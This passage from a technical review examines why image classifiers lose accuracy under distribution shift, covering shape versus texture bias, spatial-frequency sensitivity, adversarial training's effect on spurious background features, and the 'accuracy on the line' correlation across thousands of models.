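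In the experiment, people had a shape bias of 0.96, compared with 0.43 for AlexNet, 0.31 for GoogLeNet, 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.17 for VGG-16. Geirhos and Michaelis concluded that ImageNet networks classify mainly by texture, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025).

Instructions had some effect on the human score. When the team asked another group of people to ignore the shapes and report the textures, the group's shape bias was still about 0.7, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). That paper similarly found that rewording the question shifted the shape bias of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, but only within limits.

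Researchers have since applied the method to other features. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on seven kinds of conflict, including one between the low frequencies of one photograph and the high frequencies of another. People followed the low frequencies 79.5% of the time. Four recent models did so between 42% and 60% of the time, so some still favoured fine detail.

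### Local edges and global shape

Besides texture and shape, a network could use small pieces of an outline without registering how they fit together. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on several sets of images with unusual or missing textures.

In the first set, 40 silhouettes each had the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. When Baker and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the shape class and the texture class, texture had the higher probability for 23 images and shape for 17. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals, a difference that a single shape-bias score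 does not show.

The network's top five guesses included the correct class for only 2 of 20 photographs of glass figurines and 2 of 40 outline drawings. They included it for 20 of 40 plain black silhouettes, so the network must have been using some information about contours.

To find out what kind, the team took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly and altered them in two ways. They cut up and rearranged the parts of each object, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. Separately, they gave each original silhouette a jagged, saw-tooth edge, which kept the overall shape but changed the local edges. The table gives the share of images recognised, with human viewing time limited to one second:

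| | People | VGG-19 (top five) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 5 of 6 |
| Saw-tooth edges | 92% | 0 of 6 |

VGG-19 got only one of the rearranged objects wrong, a shirt, for which its top five labels included "sweatshirt". Baker and colleagues concluded that the network uses local shape but has no access to global shape.

Six images are few for such a strong conclusion. VGG-19 also often classified the jagged silhouettes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs, so the saw-tooth edges seem to have added a misleading texture as well as removing useful cues. The result for rearranged parts doesn't have this problem, and it fits BagNet's high accuracy.

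### Training on stylised images

If ImageNet networks use texture because it is enough for the task, then making texture useless should force them to learn something else. Geirhos and Michaelis's team designed Stylized-ImageNet to make texture useless. They repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of about 79,000. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one that made the conflict images, so that a network couldn't do well on the conflict test just by getting used to one algorithm.

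Tests with BagNets confirmed that local features were not enough to classify Stylized-ImageNet images well. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50's accuracy fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Features also transferred far better from stylised photographs to ordinary ones than the other way round. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs scored 82.6% on ordinary ones, while one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on stylised ones. The 82.6% suggests that shape features work on both kinds of image, but the stylised training started from a network that had already learned ImageNet, so some of that score may come from features the network kept from its earlier training.

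Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81. The effects on accuracy and robustness depended on whether the training set also included ordinary photographs:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
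| Both, then more training on ordinary | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and labels objects in Pascal VOC 2007, a separate set of photographs. Corruption error combines the error rates on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

The paper's title states that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", and the last row of the table supports the claim that the same network can improve on both. If shape features caused both improvements, in-distribution generalisation and out-of-distribution robustness would rely on at least some of the same features.

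But the network with a shape bias of 0.81 was trained only on stylised images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 16 points lower than the standard network's, and its average corruption error was slightly higher. The effect varied widely by corruption, with error falling from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise and rising from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur. Geirhos and Michaelis suggest that paintings contain too much high-frequency detail, which would lead a network to rely on sharp edges that blur removes. On a separate set of distortions, including noise and low contrast, this network beat the standard one almost everywhere, but again not on blur.

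Training on both kinds of image gave the lowest corruption error, improving results on 13 of the 15 corruptions, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. Further training on ordinary photographs restored that accuracy but reversed more than half of the improvement in corruption error. The final network beat the standard one by 0.6 points on ImageNet, or about 300 of the 50,000 validation images. It had also trained for much longer, with 45 passes through both datasets and another 60 through ImageNet, so the small gain in accuracy may not be due to shape. Later experiments examined whether shape bias caused the gains in robustness.

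### Data, objective and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated where the bias comes from. They first tested whether convolutional networks find texture easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the correct label. On large letters made of small letters, both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, which suggests that the bias comes from training on ImageNet.

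ImageNet training usually includes random cropping, which cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and enlarges it. A small crop may show fur but not the whole animal. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Other kinds of augmentation made more difference when the team combined them. Each row below adds one change to the row above, and the last three columns give accuracy:

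| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
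| + three times as many passes | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The final network did recognise more shapes. Its predictions matched the shape in 38.3% of the conflict images, up from 11.7%, and the texture in 23.3%, down from 48.4%. From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by eight points on sketches and fell by more than five on ordinary photographs. One would expect this trade-off if texture helped mainly in distribution and shape mainly under shift.

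The rows in between fit that explanation less well. Colour distortion alone produced 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, with no loss on ImageNet. The sketches are black and white, so the network may have benefited from relying less on colour. In the last three rows, shape bias rises by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches stays about the same.

Augmentation affected shape bias more than the training objective did. Hermann and colleagues compared supervised training with several self-supervised methods, then trained a classifier on the features from each. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for the supervised ResNet-50. But SimCLR also uses colour distortion and blur, and a supervised network trained with the same augmentation reached 40.4%. That network's ImageNet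 accuracy was 76.3%, slightly above the ordinary supervised network's 75.8%. A network trained to predict how far a photograph had been rotated reached a shape bias of 32.3%, so the objective can have some effect.

Changing the architecture also had small effects. Attention lets a network weight nearby positions according to their content. Replacing convolution with it gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching ResNet-50. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%.

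However, across 16 high-performing architectures trained with the same settings, shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy, the opposite of the trade-off under augmentation. Better architectures seem to extract more shape information, whereas strong augmentation makes texture less useful. Studies that compare architectures can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from studies that hold the architecture fixed. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training and found that a higher shape bias went with lower ImageNet accuracy.

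Even texture-biased networks encode a good deal of shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear decoders on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The decoders identified the shape of 66.2% of the conflict images and the texture of 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode (77.9%) than texture (65.6%). In both networks, shape decoding accuracy fell in later layers.

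More recent work also suggests that shape bias depends on the training images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) put the shape bias of most networks at 0.2 to 0.4. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs that started out blurred, faint and nearly colourless and became clearer during training, roughly as vision develops from birth to adulthood. On ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, the version with the strongest effect reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training.

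A milder version reached a shape bias of 0.70 and was more accurate than the ordinary network, 65.0% against 63.0%. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, even with the architecture fixed. In an intermediate version with a shape bias of 0.85, most of the effect came from contrast. Developing contrast alone gave 0.73, while developing sharpness alone gave 0.41.

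## Which image frequencies protect against which shifts, 2019 to 2022

Training on stylised photographs made ResNet-50 better at classifying noisy images but worse at classifying images with defocus blur. Nicolas Ford and others found that adversarial training and noise augmentation (adding random noise to the training images) also had mixed effects, improving accuracy on noisy images and many blurred ones but lowering it on images with fog or reduced contrast. In 2019, Yin and colleagues proposed that spatial frequency explains much of this variation, because a network's robustness to a shift depends on which frequencies the shift damages and which ones the network relies on.

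### The frequencies that a corruption changes

To find which frequencies each corruption adds or removes, Yin and colleagues subtracted each CIFAR-10 validation image from its corrupted version and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They then averaged the transform's magnitude over the images. Noise changed relatively high frequencies, as did many kinds of blur, which remove fine detail. Fog and contrast mostly changed low frequencies.

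They also computed a single number for each corruption, the share of the change that is high-frequency:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Here H is a high-pass filter and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values.

The row of pixels in the earlier example was 9, 5, 3, 3. Let H keep only the fastest pattern, the alternating one. Halving the contrast moves each pixel halfway towards the average of 5, which gives 7, 5, 4, 4. The change is −2, 0, 1, 1, and its squares add up to 6. The alternating part of that change is −½, ½, −½, ½, whose squares add up to 1, so the high-frequency share is 1/6. A blur that deletes only the alternating pattern has a share of 1. Random noise has an average share of 1/4, because it has equal power in each of the row's four components (the constant, two slow waves and the alternating pattern).

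The filter that Yin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 frequency components, so "high-frequency" here covers most of the spectrum and includes about 71% of white noise's energy.

### The Fourier heat map

The same approach can measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency. A Fourier heat map takes four steps:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j) and make an image U that contains only a wave of that frequency, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1.
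2. Add the wave to a test image, or subtract it, at a fixed strength v. The result is X + r·v·U, where r is +1 or −1 at random. Each colour channel gets its own random sign.
3. Measure the network's error rate on many test images altered in this way.
4. Colour the cell (i, j) of a grid by that error rate, and repeat for the other frequencies.

Yin and colleagues used a perturbation strength of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. Networks with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training did the same on CIFAR-10.

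A second test used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies, always with the same total power. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies common corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. For the low-pass network, a filter first removed high frequencies from every image. AutoAugment mixes many image transformations, and its developers had tuned it for accuracy on ordinary images.

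| | Standard | Noise augmentation | Adversarial | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
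| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Noise augmentation gained about 25 points on shot noise and lost about as many on contrast. It also gained a lot on glass blur but lost a little on motion blur.

Yin and colleagues quote a result from Ford's team in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin's own networks, average accuracy over all five severities fell much less, from 82.3% to 77.0%. The two results probably come from different networks, because 85.66% on the worst severity alone is higher than the 82.3% that Yin's standard network averaged over all five.

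Whether adversarial training made the network less robust to reduced contrast depends on whether robustness means accuracy on the altered images or the drop from accuracy on uncorrupted ones. The adversarially trained network started from only 87.3% on uncorrupted images and lost 10 points when contrast was reduced, compared with 14 for the standard network. On fog it did worse by both measures, losing 15 points compared with the standard network's 6.

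Averages over corruptions can also be misleading. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised corruption error from the standard network's 100 to 108. Corruption error divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's, so it gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the standard network handles well. On images with altered brightness, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%.

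Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet. Noise augmentation raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. A high-pass filter that removed only the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog to 64.6% and lowering it on Gaussian noise to 39.8%. The filter result is good evidence for the frequency explanation, because a filter directly controls which frequencies reach the network, whereas noise augmentation might change other things too. On CIFAR-10, however, a high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, including fog.

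AutoAugment avoided most of these trade-offs. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because they resemble corruptions in the test, and it still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, all except pixelation. The AutoAugment network had a corruption error of 64 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary images. The same training can therefore improve accuracy both in distribution and under many shifts, although the heat maps showed that the AutoAugment network was more fragile than the standard one at some frequencies.

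### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency were all that mattered, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by generating random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. They trained a network on images with this "fog noise" and tested it on real instances of the corruption:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
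|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy fell at every severity, and by 28 points at the highest, even though the heat map showed that the network had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended.

Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry fine detail, more easily than low frequencies, which carry the coarse layout and much of the information a network needs. Natural images have most of their power in the low frequencies, and networks lose accuracy much faster when these are missing than when high frequencies are.

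A more basic limitation is that a spectrum records the average strength of each wave, but not how the waves line up to form a haze or an outline, or how the change depends on the image. Reducing contrast, for example, subtracts a fraction of the image's own pattern, while fog noise is the same kind of noise whatever the image contains. Two shifts with identical spectra can therefore affect an outline or a texture quite differently. Frequency helps narrow down where a network's features are, but it can't identify a particular feature because each band of frequencies contains many.

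*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment that moves high frequencies from one photograph to another. The paper compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The standard network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 5,002 images, while the reverse was true on 2,140. Zhang and colleagues call these 2,140 images "jammed" because they think fine detail misleads the standard network on them. With high frequencies removed, the standard network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly.

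They then combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks classified correctly. The combined image received the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they recombined a jammed image's own high and low frequencies, the wrong prediction returned 99.9% of the time. The high frequencies seem to cause the wrong prediction only in combination with the low frequencies of the same image.

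The 31.8% is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues selected these images because the standard network got them wrong, so any change could only raise its accuracy on them. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group and 873 others into it, so many of them were probably borderline. Both networks also correctly classified the images that received the transplanted detail before it was added, which made those predictions harder to overturn.

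### A failure in one direction

Common corruptions change many things at once. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) tested frequency more directly in *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, using a low-pass copy of CIFAR-10. They applied the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and kept the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 components. The filtered images look almost the same as the originals.

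A 121-layer network trained on the original images had an accuracy of 93.0% on original test images but only 27.45% on filtered ones. The same kind of network trained on filtered images had an accuracy of 89.67% on the originals and did equally well on filtered images, so the shift was harmful in only one direction. Jo and Bengio had found the same asymmetry in 2017, though with a much smaller gap.

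Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this by where networks place their decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted class changes. They argue that training creates boundaries along features that help separate the classes in the training data. The original images contain predictive fine detail, so the network's predictions come to depend on it, even though coarse features would have been nearly enough. Filtering out that detail then pushes images across a boundary. A network trained on images without fine detail has no boundary along those features, so adding fine detail doesn't affect its predictions.

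To measure this, they restricted an attacker to one band of frequencies at a time. For an image x, a network F and a set S of allowed changes, the margin is the size of the smallest change in S that alters the prediction:

margin(x) = min ‖δ‖, over δ in S with F(x + δ) ≠ F(x).

The prediction depends heavily on frequency bands with small margins and hardly at all on those with large margins. On CIFAR-10, the margins were similar at all frequencies, but training on filtered images made them far larger at high frequencies. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones.

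This pattern could have come from the convolutional networks rather than the data. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the resulting images, which look nothing like photographs. On ImageNet and MNIST, the margins swapped too, although not perfectly. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, so the architecture matters somewhat, but the margins depended mostly on the data.

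### Do networks use every predictive feature?

The experiments give good evidence that networks place boundaries only along predictive features, which is different from placing them along every predictive feature. In an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions, where only one direction carried information about the label, the median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a random set of directions at right angles to it.

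The prediction that any redundant feature makes a network fragile depends on the second claim, which is false in general. The evidence is in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, the longer version of the same work by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues. They built a dataset with two features, each sufficient to classify every example. The first was a simple split, with the classes on opposite sides of a line and an adjustable gap between them. The second was a sequence of widely spaced bands that alternated between the classes. When the gap was very small, the network used the bands and almost ignored the split. Once the gap passed a certain size, the network abruptly switched to using only the split. Its test accuracy was 100% in both cases, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the change.

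MNIST may be a natural example of a network leaving useful information unused. Removing high frequencies from the training images did not reduce accuracy on the original digits, and networks trained on the originals were already insensitive to those frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that the high frequencies might still contain useful information.

So redundancy creates a risk of fragility, but whether a network becomes fragile depends on which features training selects. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues could not explain this selection, and ask why a network uses high frequencies on CIFAR-10 when it doesn't need them. This may be partly because those frequencies are not entirely redundant. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about three points, and training rewards even small gains.

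They propose removing redundant information from the training data. This works if the shift damages the information that was removed, but it can reduce robustness if the shift damages what is left. Yin and colleagues' low-pass network did much better than the standard one on glass blur, but worse on fog and contrast. High frequencies that seem redundant on ordinary images may be useful when the low ones are unreliable.

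### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training also makes networks rely less on fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased margins most at high frequencies, even though its perturbations on CIFAR-10 had hardly any high-frequency content. They compare this to their two-feature dataset, where slightly changing one feature made the network stop using the other.

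The bias towards low frequencies persists in recent networks, but adversarial training now reduces their accuracy on ordinary images by less. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) combined adversarial training with up to 50 million synthetic images and with features from an image generator. Their best CIFAR-10 network was 95.13% accurate on ordinary images and 72.03% accurate under attack, compared with 84.62% and 55.27% for a smaller, conventional network with plain adversarial training and no synthetic images. Huang, Chen and Lin didn't test natural shifts, so it is unclear whether the weakness on fog has also shrunk.

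Fog isn't the only shift on which adversarial training can do harm. In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that it also increases reliance on spurious features such as backgrounds. Their theory concerns linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features. Some features are core, meaning that they determine the answer, and the rest are spurious. For Gaussian data, they proved that the average squared error under the worst attack of size ε is

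c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack, θ is the list of weights, c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − 2/π. Adversarial training therefore balances ordinary error against the size of the weights. How one measures that size depends on the attack. If the attacker has a limited Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of θ. If the attacker may change every feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ attack), it is the sum of the absolute weights.

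Suppose a core and a spurious feature always have the same value in training. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature then makes the same predictions as a model with a weight of ½ on each. With a Euclidean budget ε, an attacker can shift the first model's prediction by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε, so adversarial training favours using both features. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift either prediction by ε, so spreading the weight has no advantage. But if the spurious feature has twice the scale, a weight of ½ on that feature alone gives the same predictions, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift them by only ½ε. Adversarial training then favours the spurious feature, and the model fails if that feature's link with the core feature breaks at test time.

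Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two kinds of attack (Euclidean and ℓ∞) and five attack sizes. On ImageNet-C, accuracy stayed a roughly constant fraction of ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the standard ones. They attribute the difference to backgrounds, because ImageNet-C's corruptions damage the object and background alike, while ObjectNet breaks the usual link between them. But ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints and rotations might also contribute, since they change the object's outline. And the constant fraction on ImageNet-C could result from gains on noise cancelling losses on fog.

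Tests that change only the background are more convincing. ImageNet-9 contains images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from either another photograph of the same class or a photograph of a random class. If a network relies on backgrounds, its accuracy is lower on the random ones. This gap was larger than in standard networks for nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks and five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. In the most extreme ResNet-50, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% in the standard ResNet-50.

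The results were similar on Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95% of training examples show water birds over water or land birds over land. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on each network's fixed features. All the networks trained against Euclidean attacks, and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, lost more accuracy than the standard network when bird and background didn't match.

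A background can be robust in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined, since a small perturbation can't turn a lake into a forest, and still be useless for recognising a water bird on land. Moayeri and colleagues showed that adding a spurious feature can help against adversarial attacks. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, choosing colours that correlated with the class. Networks trained on these images were more accurate under attack when the correlation was stronger, as long as it also held in the test images.

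In theory, this trade-off isn't inevitable. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, trained on data in which the two usually agree and tested on data in which they agree half the time. Training on perturbed data lowered test accuracy when the features were strongly correlated and the spurious one separated the classes more easily. But ℓ∞ perturbations could raise it when the correlation was moderate, or when the core feature separated the classes more easily. This fits the weaker and less consistent effect of ℓ∞ training in the background tests. However, all the experiments used synthetic two-dimensional data, because it is hard to measure how easily a feature such as a background separates the classes in real photographs.

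## Why accuracy before and after a shift usually rises together, 2019 to 2025

Filtering images or swapping backgrounds tests a few networks on one feature at a time. Researchers can also compare many models on the same two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. If accuracy on the two rises together, the same features may be responsible. The correlation is very strong on many test sets, but it is weaker evidence about features than it seems.

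### New test sets for old benchmarks

When Recht and colleagues collected ImageNet-v2 in 2019, they also collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10. They tested more than 60 ImageNet models and more than 30 CIFAR-10 models, from methods that preceded deep learning to the best networks of the time. Every model lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. These formulas predict a model's new accuracy, in percent, from its original accuracy:

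- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. On ImageNet, for example, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while one of the best networks fell only from 82.9% to 72.2%. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old test images, the newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

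How much accuracy changed depended on how the new test photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues paid online workers to mark which candidate photographs showed a given class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they used the photographs that workers selected most often, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the selection rates of the original photographs. In both cases, plotting the models' new accuracy against their original accuracy gave points close to a straight line.

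Recht and colleagues also showed that such a line can arise without any assumption about features. Suppose each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

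Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of Φ. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. After this transform, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill, so plotting accuracy on one test set against accuracy on the other gives a straight line.

For example, suppose σ is 1 on both test sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A model with 60% accuracy on the old images gets 46.0% on the new ones, a model with 76% gets 63.8%, and a model with 90% gets 82.3%. The more accurate models lose less accuracy, as they did on the real test sets. Recht and colleagues offered this only to illustrate how a line could arise.

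### Effective robustness, calculated for one model

Taori and colleagues extended the comparison in 2020 to 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts. They converted each accuracy to log-odds, which has nearly the same effect as the probit, and fitted a trend line to 78 standard models. The line explained almost all the variation between models on ImageNet-v2, 95% on ObjectNet and 83% on one set of video frames.

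A model's effective robustness, ρ, is its distance above this line. One of the most accurate models, EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, had trained on 300 million additional images. It scored 88.3% on ImageNet and 80.8% on ImageNet-v2, where the line predicts 79.7%. Its effective robustness was therefore

ρ = 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

The result depends on which line is used. The formula that Recht and colleagues fitted to untransformed accuracies predicts only 77.8% for this model, which would give an effective robustness of 3.0 points. But none of the models used to fit that formula scored above 83% on ImageNet, so applying it at 88.3% is an extrapolation.

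Of the 204 models, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, and few of these were much above the line on ImageNet-v2. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised and ordinary photographs, then on ordinary ones again, had an effective robustness of −0.04 points. Effective robustness to synthetic changes also did not predict effective robustness on ImageNet-v2, with a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

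Training on more varied data helped most, though not reliably. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, but one trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. Networks that Taori and colleagues trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the same line, so more images of the same kind don't seem to increase effective robustness.

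On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and toys, effective robustness reached 29.1 points for models trained on more data, 11.2 for a network trained with heavy data augmentation and 22.7 for an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network was also 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its standard counterpart. A training method can therefore greatly change how a network handles renditions but have little effect on new photographs, which suggests that the two shifts affect different features.

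### Thousands of models on the same lines

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to find out how general the pattern was. The table shows some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains after the probit transform.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
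| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog corruption | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the size of a network, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. Random forests were on the same line as deep networks, and so were nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images. These methods seem unlikely to all use the same features, so the line probably depends more on how the two test sets are related than on any particular model's features.

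Miller and colleagues proved a result that makes this idea precise for a simple case. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Images of class y are scattered around a centre yμ, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

A distribution shift multiplies μ by α, adds a random vector βΔ and multiplies the noise by γ. In an image with many pixels, a random direction is nearly at right angles to θ, so the added vector hardly affects the classifier. This leaves

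Φ⁻¹(acc(C, Q)) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc(C, P)),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for images with d pixel values. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifier's weights, meaning that it weakens all the useful features by the same factor and doesn't single out the ones a particular model uses. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ.

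### What a rising line implies about features

The simplest explanation for accuracy rising together on both test sets is that the same features produce it on both. But different features could also improve together. A better architecture might extract more texture, which helps with photographs, and more shape, which helps with sketches. Hermann and colleagues found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy across the architectures they compared, which fits this second explanation.

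A line can also rise because the shift leaves spurious features predictive. Suppose that a model adds up two cues, an object's shape and its background. Each cue averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The models differ only in how much weight they put on the background, compared with a weight of 1 on shape. The table gives their accuracy on the training distribution and under three shifts:

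| Weight on background | Training distribution | Both cues 30% weaker | Background uninformative | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 83.9% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When both cues are 30% weaker, models that were more accurate before the shift are also more accurate after it, and the model that relies most on the background does best. When the background is uninformative or reversed, the same models show the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy before the shift going with lower accuracy after it. When accuracy before and after a shift rises together, this therefore shows only that using the background didn't hurt the models on that test set, not that they ignored it.

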